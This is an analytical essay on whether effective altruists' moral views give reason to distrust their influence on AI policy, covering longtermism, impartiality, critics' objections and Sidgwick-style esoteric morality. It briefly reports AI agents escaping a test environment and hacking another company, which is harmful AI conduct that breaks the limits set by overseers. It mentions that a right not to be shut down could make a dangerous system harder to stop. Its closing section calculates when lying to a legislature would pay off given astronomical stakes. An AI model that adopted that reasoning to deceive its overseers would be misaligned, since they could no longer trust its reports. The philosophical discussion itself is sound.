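# Whether Effective Altruists' Moral Views Are a Reason to Distrust Their Role in AI Governance

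## Effective altruism and its part in AI policy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then doing it. It took shape among philosophers and charity analysts in the late 2000s, and its first large concern was global poverty. Since then, a growing share of its people and money has gone to reducing the risk that advanced artificial intelligence might kill or permanently disempower humanity. This work helped establish AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, as a research field. People with ties to the movement now advise legislatures, work in think tanks and government offices, test AI models for dangerous abilities, and work at the companies that build them.

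Effective altruists' influence has drawn opposition, including from Trump administration officials who attacked the movement by name in September 2026. Much of the criticism concerns effective altruists' moral views: whose welfare they count, how heavily they weigh it, and what they might do to bring about a good result. Whether such views are a reason to distrust someone's role in AI governance depends first on what the views are and who holds them.

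### Origins

The movement traces its ideas to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In November 1971, some nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter, and rich countries were sending far less than the relief would cost. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to save the child, even if it muddies their clothes. Most readers accept that much, but the principle applies however far away the person in need is and however many others could help but don't. A stranger in Bengal therefore has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, though most people regard it as charity, and that morality requires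 us to "look beyond the interests of our own society".

Singer's argument does not depend on the premise that only results matter. He excuses a person from helping when it would mean doing something "wrong in itself", so people who believe in fixed moral rules can also accept the argument.

Singer argued in his essay that people should give, but he left open where the money would do the most good. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which ranks charities by the good they do per dollar. Earlier evaluations of charities had looked at things like overheads and executive pay, according to the philosopher Theodore Lechterman, quoted in an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least 10 percent of their income. The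 movement got its name on 3 December 2011, when seventeen people who were founding an umbrella organisation voted to call it the "Centre for Effective Altruism", according to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019).

Effective altruism's interest in AI came from a neighbouring movement, the rationalists, an online community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rationalists had discussed since the 2000s how a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity, and the two groups came to share many members. Effective altruism also attracted large donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who put their fortune behind the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It is now called Coefficient Giving, as the student magazine 34th Street (2026) notes. In 2022 a candidate from the movement, Carrick Flynn, ran for Congress in Oregon and lost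 the primary. *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022), by the sympathetic journalist Dylan Matthews, attributes the hostility that arose in those years to the movement's growth, since a multi-billion-dollar complex that hopes to influence American politics invites far more outside criticism than a few philosophers giving away modest incomes.

### Commitments, and the sum that leads to extinction

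MacAskill defines effective altruism as both research into how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and action on the findings. As a working assumption, "good" means people's wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition does not require anyone to give up a particular share of income, but it excludes any view that the wellbeing of one's co-nationals counts for more than that of foreigners. This exclusion matters because the movement advises national governments.

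The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* adds a method for choosing among causes. A problem ranks higher if it affects many beings (importance, or scale), if few people already work on it (neglectedness), and if more work would make a visible difference (tractability). These criteria often conflict, because the biggest problems tend to have many people working on them already, while neglected problems tend to be hard. AI risk seemed to rank high on this test when almost nobody worked on it, though nobody could say with much confidence how tractable it was.

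The Centre also asks people to compare options by expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 10 percent chance of saving 100 lives is better than saving 5 for certain, because it saves an expected 10 lives. Even a small chance of preventing human extinction can then have a higher expected value than distributing malaria nets, because so many lives are at stake.

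GiveWell estimates that the $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 saved about 36,000 lives (*Inside effective altruism*, MIT Technology Review, 2022). That is about $5,200 a life, or 190 lives per million dollars. Suppose that a million dollars of AI safety research would lower the probability of human extinction by one in a billion, and that one trillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. Both figures are invented for this example.

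| Use of $1 million | Lives at stake | Change in probability | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets and medicine | n/a | n/a | about 190 |
| Extinction risk, counting people alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| Extinction risk, counting future people too | 1,008 billion | 1 in 1 billion | about 1,008 |

The nets save more than twenty times as many lives in expectation as the research if only living people count, but the research saves about five times as many as the nets if future people count too. In general, lowering extinction risk by Δp beats saving L lives for certain whenever Δp × N is greater than L, where N is the number of people whose lives depend on humanity's survival. Because N is enormous, a tiny Δp is enough. In this example, it only has to exceed roughly one in five billion. That inequality provides much of the support for longtermism, the view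 that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the first priority.

A person can dispute this argument at several points. They can deny that anyone loses out if future people never come to exist, which removes the trillion future lives from the calculation; MacAskill deliberately leaves this question open in his definition. They can also refuse to stake much on tiny probabilities. Finally, Δp is a guess, and MacAskill grants that no randomised trial could measure the probability of extinction over the next two centuries, let alone how much a grant would change it. If Δp is one in a trillion, the research saves about one expected life, compared with 190 for the nets.

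The middle row leaves out future people, and the research still beats the nets if a million dollars lowers the risk by more than about one in 40 million. Someone who thinks AI has a substantial chance of killing everybody within a few decades may well believe it does. The public argument often misses that a person can therefore put AI risk first out of concern for people now alive, so a fear of extinction is poor evidence that someone is a longtermist.

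### What most members believe and what only some do

Effective altruists disagree among themselves about most of the ideas that attract the most criticism. The most important example is consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. MacAskill insists that effective altruism is compatible with side constraints, which are rules, such as not lying, that hold even when breaking them would bring better results. The Centre lists consequentialism among the principles it holds with less confidence, and says it wants to avoid reasoning that the ends justify the means.

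MacAskill acknowledges, though, that he built his definition partly to be publicly useful, so that people of many moral outlooks could sign up to it. Such a definition cannot show what members believe. Surveys are better evidence of that, and they give critics some support. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members that MacAskill cites, 52.8 percent leaned towards utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing) and another 12.6 percent towards some other consequentialist view. Only 3.9 percent chose deontology, the family of theories built on duties and constraints. A quarter had no opinion or did not know the terms. The sample was not random, and MacAskill doubts that all the respondents understood the words. Still, consequentialist leanings look common among members, although membership does not require them.

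Longtermism divides the movement more evenly. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that in an earlier round of the survey, 46 percent of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 percent disagreed. Forty-one percent rejected risk-neutrality, the willingness to follow expected value even when doing so will probably achieve nothing, and 37 percent accepted it. Support also varies for the views that outsiders find strangest. Fifty-six percent thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that ants can have experiences such as pain, but only 27 percent thought that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds, and 43 percent rejected that idea.

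In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that about 70 percent of the roughly 1,850 respondents to the 2024 survey put AI risk at or near the top of their priorities, and about 70 percent put global health and poverty there. Asked to divide the movement's resources, they gave 35.0 percent to longtermist causes, 36.6 percent to helping people in the near term, and most of the rest to animals. The most engaged respondents leaned further towards longtermist causes. Ballan also reports that respondents who favoured deferring to mainstream experts tended to give AI risk a lower priority.

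The movement's leaders would rather people not equate it with any one of these causes. The head of the Centre wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism".

### Who counts as an effective altruist

Effective altruism has no membership roll. Some people take the giving pledge, some attend the conferences, and others just read the online forum. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited answers from anyone who broadly identified with the movement or engaged with it "however loosely". *Demographics*, by Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the survey, describes a hidden and fluctuating population with no complete list to check a sample against. Every percentage above therefore describes only the people who chose to answer. The same is true of the familiar figures of 70 percent left-leaning, 68.8 percent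 male and 75 percent white, which Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, take from the 2024 round. Those figures may or may not fit the much smaller set of people who work on AI policy.

Critics and the people they criticise dispute who counts as an effective altruist, because each side benefits from its own definition. Critics tend to include anyone who has taken the movement's money or shared a house with one of its founders. Many of these people say they never joined, or have left. The label became a liability after the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. It also hinders political alliances with people who have no interest in moral philosophy. Many former effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours now focuses mainly on AI,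 and some local groups have taken neutral names while keeping much the same causes. Some effective altruists dislike this drift because they fear that people who stop discussing their ultimate goals will lose sight of them.

The best-known case is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of the movement. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not "identify with that terminology". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 post on the movement's forum, disputed this impression of distance from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later joined Anthropic. Amanda Askell, an early employee who also played down the connection, was once married to MacAskill. Daniela Amodei has since compared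 herself to someone who shares some views with a political ideology but has no political affiliation.

Marriages and old friendships show that people know each other and have probably heard each other's arguments, but they are weak evidence of what someone believes. A person's denial that they are an effective altruist is also weak evidence when the label could harm them. It seems safest to reserve "effective altruist" for people who identify with the movement, and to call people and organisations "EA-linked" if they have only taken its funding or once worked in its institutions. By that usage the Amodeis are not effective altruists, but their company, Anthropic, is EA-linked because Bankman-Fried was an early investor.

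### Where EA-linked people work on AI policy

Links to effective altruism vary in strength, from founders who helped write its principles to employees who may not know where a grant came from.

- Coefficient Giving is the main funder. Longview Philanthropy and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn also give to work on AI risk.
- Fellowships place people with technical training in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has had Open Philanthropy money, sends fellows to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.
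- Research centres and think tanks include the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which started with an Open Philanthropy grant. MacAskill wrote in 2019 that the Cambridge centre and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, since closed, were advising the American and British governments and the United Nations.
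- Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities. METR, in Berkeley, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, an Open Philanthropy grantee.
- Among companies, Nolan and Forlini name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as places to which many adherents have gravitated.
- Advocacy groups include the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations that formally endorsed the Centre's definition of effective altruism.

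### Four questions in one quarrel

Arguments about this network usually combine several accusations, any of which could be sound even if the others fail. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion column about Anthropic, is typical. He dismisses the company's warnings as "sci-fi" and calls it hypocritical for selling powerful models and revising its earlier safety commitments. He says the restrictions it lobbies for would handicap its competitors and benefit a firm that investors had just valued at about $1.5 trillion. He also objects to an "insular" worldview guiding national policy, with help from think tanks, advocacy groups and a journalism centre that Moskovitz helps to fund.

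Whether effective altruists' claims about AI are true depends on how AI systems behave, how quickly they improve and how well people can control them. Discovering that every effective altruist was a fraud would not change the probability of an AI catastrophe. Many people outside the movement share the worry. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. They also report that opponents of regulation use attacks on effective altruism to discredit this wider concern, but the movement's ethics, however bad, would not show that the concern is unfounded.

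Most legislators cannot check technical claims themselves and have to rely on what people tell them. So it matters whether those people say what they believe and whether they formed their beliefs with care. Moral views could be relevant here, since a person who judges acts only by their results might think a lie justified if it made extinction less likely. But even a scrupulously honest person can be wrong about AI.

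A person has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest risks distorting the judgment that their primary duty requires. An official who owns shares in a company she regulates has one even if she has never made a biased decision, because the term describes her circumstances rather than her conduct. It is less clear whether a career built on one funder's grants creates a conflict, and even less clear whether a moral conviction can count as an interest at all.

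An influence on policy is legitimate if citizens have reason to accept it even when they disagree with the results. A donor could be sincere, right about AI and have no financial stake, yet still have more say over the law than anyone in a democracy should, while an elected minister with mistaken beliefs about AI may have every right to decide. False claims call for rebuttal, and conflicts of interest call for disclosure or recusal. But if the problem is that private money has too much weight in policymaking, none of these will solve it, and any limit would have to apply to donors of every moral outlook.

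## The objection that effective altruists put the wrong people first

Some critics of effective altruists in government accept that they are sincere, and even that they are honest. They object to the people effective altruists are trying to help. The argument has four steps:

1. People who shape a state's policy owe priority to that state's people.
2. Effective altruists give everyone's welfare equal weight.
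3. People who shape policy act on their own moral views.
4. So effective altruists who shape policy will trade citizens' interests away whenever outsiders stand to gain more.

Critics seldom state the third step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Effective altruists accept something close to the second step. Rubenstein's *The Lessons of Effective Altruism* describes Carol Sue Snowden, a librarian in Columbus, Ohio, who left her savings to the city's library and seven local schools. Most people would admire her, but by the movement's standards she gave to the wrong causes. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* gives an example closer to government, a charity that helps former prisoners find work in their communities for $10,000 a week. GiveWell's figures imply that malaria nets and medicine save a life for roughly $5,200, so a year of that programme costs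 as much as saving about 100 lives abroad. A donor may well prefer the nets, but a mayor who closed the city's own programme for that reason and sent the money overseas would have misunderstood the job.

### The nationalist version

The argument reached national politics in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A few days later Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies broadly agreed. President Trump called such fears a hoax. The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted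 ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former AI czar, argued that groups linked to the movement form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could handicap the United States against its competitors. Sacks had been using the phrase since at least November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his claim that effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI in a $1 billion plot.

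These criticisms don't explain what is wrong with the movement's ethics. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* (2026), complains that Michael never said why a movement that encourages altruism is dystopian. Sacks's point about competitiveness is a prediction about how regulation would affect American industry, and whether it is right doesn't depend on the regulators' moral views.

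A memo that surfaced later that month comes closer to an argument. Its author accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), the Axios story that revealed the memo, reports that a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House wrote it, and that it circulated there. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), overstates the memo's standing by calling it a White House memo. According to Singer, the memo's title describes it as opposition research. The author names Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. He also lists abortion, veganism and civil-rights-style protections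 for "digital minds", but does not directly tie any of them to Amodei.

Friendly newsletters gave more of the reasoning. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* objects that the movement puts "utility" above duties to family, God and country. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, describes effective altruists as "space-agnostic", meaning that a life counts the same wherever it is, and adds that many extend this to other species. She cites research by Rethink Priorities in which three chickens, or 32 shrimp, have the same "moral weight" as one human. By her figures, farms kill at least 400 billion shrimp a year. If the ratio were used as an exchange rate, those shrimp would equal 12.5 billion humans, more than are alive today. She acknowledges that Rethink Priorities warns against reading its figures as ratios of absolute worth. Zachary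 Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes".

The nationalist objection is stronger when it leaves out concern for shrimp and rests on what a government owes its citizens. A government taxes its citizens, can imprison them, and in wartime can conscript them. It justifies these powers partly by promising to look after them. An official is in this respect like a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. If the trustee gives the money to a needier child, he betrays the child it belongs to, however much good the gift does. The critic also reads the movement correctly here, because MacAskill's definition of effective altruism excludes any view on which the wellbeing of co-nationals counts for more than that of other people.

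### What an office requires

The trustee can also believe that all children matter equally. He may act on that belief with his own salary, but it doesn't entitle him to take money from the inheritance. Defence lawyers and doctors likewise put their clients and patients first without thinking them more valuable than other people. An effective altruist who takes a government job can accept its duties in the same way.

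Effective altruists have an impartial reason to support governments putting their own citizens first. A government usually knows its own people's needs better than other people's, and its people can vote it out if it neglects them. A world where each government looks after its own citizens, and helps others within limits its citizens accept, probably goes better than one where every official privately pursues the good of humanity.

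I think the difficulty lies in how firmly that reasoning binds.

An official who serves citizens only because doing so usually produces the best results has a reason to stop once she believes that humanity's survival is at stake, and many effective altruists believe that it is at stake in AI policy. An official who treats her oath as a limit on how she may pursue good results will keep it anyway. Singer's 1972 argument is compatible with her view, since it doesn't require people to do anything wrong in itself. The distinction between a person's ethics and the duties of an office therefore answers the objection for only some effective altruists. Surveys suggest that consequentialist leanings are common in the movement, but people may not act on them at work.

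Many EA-linked people hold no public office. A bishop who lobbies for refugees isn't breaking any duty to put citizens first, and neither is a charity that lobbies for foreign aid. Such advocates owe legislators honesty, and legislators can discount their advice. Think-tank researchers are in much the same position. But a fellow in a congressional office works for a member of Congress and, through the member, for the voters, no matter who pays her salary.

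Even an official guided by impartiality would often give the same advice as a nationalist, since an AI catastrophe would kill Americans too. Suppose a safety rule lowers the probability of human extinction by one in 100,000. The table uses the same invented figure of one trillion future people as the earlier example.

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Americans alive now | 340 million | 3,400 |
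| Everyone alive now | 8 billion | 80,000 |
| Everyone alive now and future people | 1,008 billion | about 10 million |

If only Americans bear the burden of the rule, an official who counts only Americans will back it as long as that burden is less than the equivalent of 3,400 lives. An official who counts everyone alive will accept a burden equivalent to as many as 80,000 lives. The two disagree only when the burden falls between those figures, but that range becomes enormous if the second official also counts future people. So the nationalist is right that an impartial official might ask Americans for sacrifices that a patriotic one would not.

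Whether AI policies fall in that range depends on their costs and on how much they reduce the risk. Testing models before release and making companies report incidents would also protect people from smaller disasters. Singer recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. An official who cared only about Americans could want rules to prevent such incidents.

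The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the group Humans First asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. The newspaper traces the campaign to effective altruists, so the letter is weak evidence that the policy arose independently of them. Still, the signatories evidently saw no conflict between the policy and putting America first.

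### Harms to people living now

Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and working conditions argue that concern for billions of future people draws attention away from people AI already harms, who often belong to marginalised groups. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru criticised effective altruists' influence on AI safety in *Wired* in 2022. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes the argument more fully. It is a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making.

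Loi and colleagues object to expected-value calculations in which even a small chance of extinction can outweigh any harm confined to the present. They argue that the probability of extinction comes from polls of experts, which record personal judgments about something that has never happened, unlike a coin's chance of landing heads, which rests on repeated trials. They also argue that rights don't belong in the calculation, because benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

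Loi and colleagues add a criticism that longtermists could accept on their own terms. Violations of human rights might erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might fail to coordinate against a threat to humanity's survival. They suspect that longtermists neglect such long causal chains because the chains are harder to model than a machine that escapes control, though they concede that this needs empirical research.

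This complaint is in tension with the nationalist one. AlgorithmWatch's examples include the conditions of workers who train AI systems, many of whom an "America first" policy would leave out. AlgorithmWatch objects to adding up welfare across time and does not seek to rank people by nationality. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a related difference between researchers worried about catastrophe, whose work expresses mainly utilitarian values, and researchers worried about social harms, who lean towards prioritarian or egalitarian ones. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Suppose one policy brings 100 units of benefit to comfortable people and another brings 60 to people who face discrimination. A utilitarian would pick the first, but a prioritarian who gives the worst off double weight would pick the second, because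 its 60 units would count as 120.

Loi and colleagues claim that longtermists cannot treat present harms as comparably important without abandoning their method. That is true of someone who counts trillions of future people and always maximises expected value. Many effective altruists do neither. In the survey described earlier, more respondents rejected risk-neutrality than accepted it. People who expect a catastrophe within their own lifetimes are also worried about people living now, including marginalised people. Singer thinks some in the movement have focused too much on extinction, but he writes that controlling AI to prevent extremely serious harm is no longer a long-term matter.

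Bristow and colleagues doubt that the two sets of concerns can be separated so neatly. Bias and inequality will last for the foreseeable future, so "short term" is a poor name for them, and failures of control may cause serious harm within a decade. Both groups of researchers worry about competitive pressure and companies' limited accountability, and they support many of the same policies. They disagree most sharply about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will naturally see money spent on preventing it as money taken from real victims.

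Even if the policies are compatible, they can still compete for limited money and attention. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. To show that this displaced work on present harms, they would need evidence that some of the money would otherwise have gone to that work. A legislature's time is more plausibly fixed than a donor's budget, but Loi and colleagues name no law that lost a protection for workers or minorities because legislators were busy with extinction. The danger they describe is real for anyone who takes the calculation literally, but they offer little evidence that it has already changed the law.

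### The charge of eugenic ancestry

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also criticize the movement's origins. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, movements that hope technology will let people exceed ordinary human limits. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced these ideas to eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who has children. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics think this history undermines the legitimacy of work on AI risk. Defenders reply that the acronym conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

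An idea's origins by themselves prove little about it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both committed eugenicists, and researchers now use their methods to measure racial bias in hiring software. Origins matter when the idea still has its original fault, or when people hold it only because they inherited it. Eugenicists ranked human beings by their supposed quality and wanted policy to follow the ranking. Effective altruists' commitment to equal concern for everyone's welfare contradicts that, at least on its face. A critic would have to show that effective altruists still rank people elsewhere in their views, for instance by preferring a future populated by "better" people.

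Dossier makes a charge of this more useful kind from the political right. It objects that Singer denies that newborn infants have the same claim to life as self-aware persons, and so makes cognition the measure of human value. Because the charge concerns a living philosopher's views, readers can assess it without tracing the movement's intellectual ancestry. Singer answers that the memo's author dug up his most controversial statements on matters outside effective altruism without showing that they had influenced the movement. His reply is fair but limited. His views on infants would discredit an adviser on AI testing only if the adviser shared them and they affected the advice.

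### Where impartiality would change the advice

Impartiality should make the most difference to policies that move benefits across a border, or from humans to nonhumans. Immigration is a familiar example outside AI, and Nolan and Forlini note that some effective altruists have advocated open borders.

Nationalists and effective altruists seem to agree on export controls for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* credits Ben Buchanan, an official in the Biden White House, with a role in restricting the export of top-end chips to China. If Buchanan belongs to the network that critics describe, he does not fit well with the charge that its members put foreigners first. But the two outlooks support the controls for different reasons. A nationalist values an American advantage for its own sake. An impartial adviser must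 also count what Chinese patients and workers lose when their country has less computing power, and can support the controls only if they make the whole world safer or better off. If she came to think that American companies were more reckless than Chinese ones, she would have to change her advice, whereas the nationalist would probably want safer American companies and the same controls.

The two would differ more sharply over sharing AI's economic benefits with other countries. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth less to a person the more they already have. In one simple version, its value is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar does 80 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $80,000. An impartial adviser who accepted this would want much of the revenue from any tax on AI profits to go abroad. A nationalist might approve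 some of that spending to win allies or prevent instability, but would stop when Americans no longer gained from it. An official who wanted to go further would need voters' consent, as with any other foreign aid.

Legal protection for AI systems would extend impartiality beyond humans. If some future system could suffer, an effective altruist who counts all suffering equally might want limits on how companies train, use or delete it, and those limits would leave people worse off. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an *Economist* leader that ran under this title in Hindustan Times, warns that such views could redirect resources away from people suffering today, though it also says that attacking the movement as a cult is too crude. Effective altruists would probably disagree about legal protection for AI. A right not to be shut down, for example, could make a dangerous system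 harder to stop, so anyone who puts preventing extinction first would have a strong reason to oppose it.

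## The objection that their ethics permits deception

Legislators depend on an adviser's honesty even more than on her loyalty. If she says openly that foreigners or future people matter as much as citizens do, citizens can argue with her. They can't if she hides that view, or if she defends a law on one ground but wants it for another.

The objection is that effective altruists have a moral reason to be dishonest. For a consequentialist, a lie is wrong only when it has worse results than the truth would. Someone who believes this will lie, or break a promise or a law, whenever she expects that to do more good. A successful lie can also do more good when more is at stake, so a person who thinks she is preventing human extinction should find more such occasions than someone who runs a food bank.

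Dossier puts the complaint crudely, listing "truth itself" among the things the movement ranks below utility. The *Economist* leader in Hindustan Times, which also ran in Spanish on 3 October as Infobae's *La idea más importante del siglo* (2026), is more careful. It objects that effective altruists' calculus downplays ordinary imperatives such as keeping promises, and that in a crude moral arithmetic even a small chance of extinction outweighs the concerns of people alive today. It never accuses effective altruists of lying.

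### Sidgwick's secret morality

Sidgwick, a utilitarian, was the first to work the problem out in detail. In *Methods of Ethics*, his Victorian treatise on moral theory, he starts from a mild case in which someone asks a man how he voted in a secret ballot. Lies usually do harm by misleading the hearer and by weakening trust in what people say. Here it is useful to mislead the questioner, and if nobody believed anyone's account of their vote, the ballot would only become more secret. The voter can lie and be glad if everyone in his position does the same. He has replaced a simple rule against lying with a more complicated one that he would be happy to make public.

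Other exceptions work only if few people make them, because a useful rule may survive an occasional breach but not frequent ones. Someone who broke such a rule for a good end wouldn't want others to copy him, so he would have a reason to hide what he did. Sidgwick concluded that a utilitarian may be right to do in secret what would be wrong in the open, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Sidgwick even held that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

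Sidgwick thought such cases would be very rare, because a conscientious person could seldom be sure that his example wouldn't weaken the rule, and concealment would damage his own habit of telling the truth. He expected an enlightened utilitarian usually to side with a common moral rule against a profession that had relaxed it for itself, because groups mostly relax rules for their own convenience. He also saw that the secret liar depends on other people having a different morality. Nobody in a society of enlightened utilitarians could justify a lie while hoping that others in the same position would tell the truth, since the others would reason as he did.

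But these cautions all concern consequences, so they give little protection against someone who feels sure that nobody will find out and that a great deal depends on the lie.

### "Government House" and its defenders

The philosopher Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In his comparison, the governors teach the local people simple rules but exempt themselves when they think they know better. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams saw a strain within the person who holds the theory, as well as an insult to the governed. She has to step back from her own honesty and loyalty and judge them as means to good results, even though they are part of who she is.

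The comparison with AI policy is uncomfortable because a small group of people, many with similar educations, believe they understand a danger that the public does not. According to *The Economist*, plenty of effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI.

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick. They accept that consequentialism sometimes makes it right to do secretly what one couldn't defend in public, but deny that this refutes it. In one of their cases, a general lets off a deserter who has two small children, but keeps it secret because the army would weaken if soldiers learned that fathers could desert unpunished. In another, a surgeon could kill one patient on the operating table and use his organs to save four others. They say the killing would be right if nobody would ever find out and the surgeon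 would never be tempted to repeat it. They add that real doctors never have such certainty, and that nobody should recommend the act even in private.

The surgeon example will stand out to anyone deciding whether to trust Singer's followers, but the example closest to the movement is much milder. A consequentialist may believe that comfortable people should give away everything they can spare, but publicly ask for 10 percent because a harsher demand would put people off and raise less money. Ten percent is the figure in the movement's best-known pledge. In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets* (2023), the podcaster Joe Walker asked Singer whether the recommendation was a case of esoteric morality. Singer said it was, if the lower figure does bring in more. But he would readily tell anyone who pressed the point that giving more would be better, and he had not endorsed the 10 percent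 guideline for some years.

A charity that asks for less than it thinks people owe hasn't lied to anyone. A fair test of whether someone is simplifying or deceiving is whether they will give the fuller answer when asked, as Singer will. The same test applies to AI policy. An adviser promoting a bill may start with the benefits a senator cares about, such as less fraud. But if her main worry is extinction and she denies it when the senator asks, she has deceived him.

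De Lazari-Radek and Singer also give five reasons for openness:

- A shared moral code helps people trust one another.
- Open discussion catches mistakes.
- Elites easily convince themselves that their privileges serve everyone.
- Children have to learn morality in public.
- Most people would rather not be deceived, which counts for a utilitarian who thinks it good to satisfy people's preferences.

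For these reasons they would avoid esoteric morality in most circumstances. The philosopher Brad Hooker, replying in *Publicity in morality*, explains why they can't rule it out. A standard consequentialist judges every act by its results, including acts of recommending and blaming. The questions of whether to do something and whether to approve of it aloud can therefore have different answers.

Some philosophers think this disqualifies the theory, because a moral theory must meet a "publicity condition". *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) distinguishes three versions of this condition. The weakest excludes a theory only if its own standard could require everyone to stop believing it. A stricter version excludes a theory if its standard could require even one person to stop believing it. The strictest, from John Rawls, requires that everyone could accept the theory and acknowledge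 to each other that they do. Esoteric morality fails the second version and therefore the third. Eggleston argues that even the most plausible version demands too much and begs the question against theories like utilitarianism. He may be right, but whether or not consequentialism is true, a legislator needs to know if someone who believes it will tell her the truth.

### When a lie would pay

Earlier discussions of esoteric morality used examples with much smaller stakes, such as a deserter or four hospital patients. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians should care above all about reducing existential risk, because so many people could live in the future if humanity spreads through space. By his estimate, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying that expansion by more than 10 million years. The delay would take up only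 a small part of a future that could last for billions of years, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it. Bostrom's argument isn't about lying, but a person who accepts it and thinks a lie would lower the risk seems to have very little reason not to tell it.

Suppose an adviser wants to exaggerate the results of a safety test so that a legislature will pass a law. Let *V* be the value of the future and *q* the chance that someone exposes her. If legislators believe her, the probability of extinction falls by *b*. If they find out, it rises by *d*, because they stop listening to her and her allies. Finally, *m* is the ordinary wrong of lying, measured in the same units as *V*. The lie pays if:

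*V*[(1 − *q*)*b* − *qd*] > *m*

When *V* is very large, *m* is negligible and only the sign of the bracket matters. The bracket is positive when *q* is less than *b*/(*b* + *d*). If *b* is one in a million and *d* is ten in a million, the lie has positive expected value only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 11 (about 9 percent).

The table uses those values and the same invented figure of one trillion future people. Suppose the adviser thinks lying to a legislature is as bad as 1,000 deaths, a much harsher view than most people take.

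| Chance of exposure | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,600 | about 454,000 |
| 9% | 80 | about 10,000 |
| 10% | −800 | about −101,000 |
| 20% | −9,600 | about −1.2 million |

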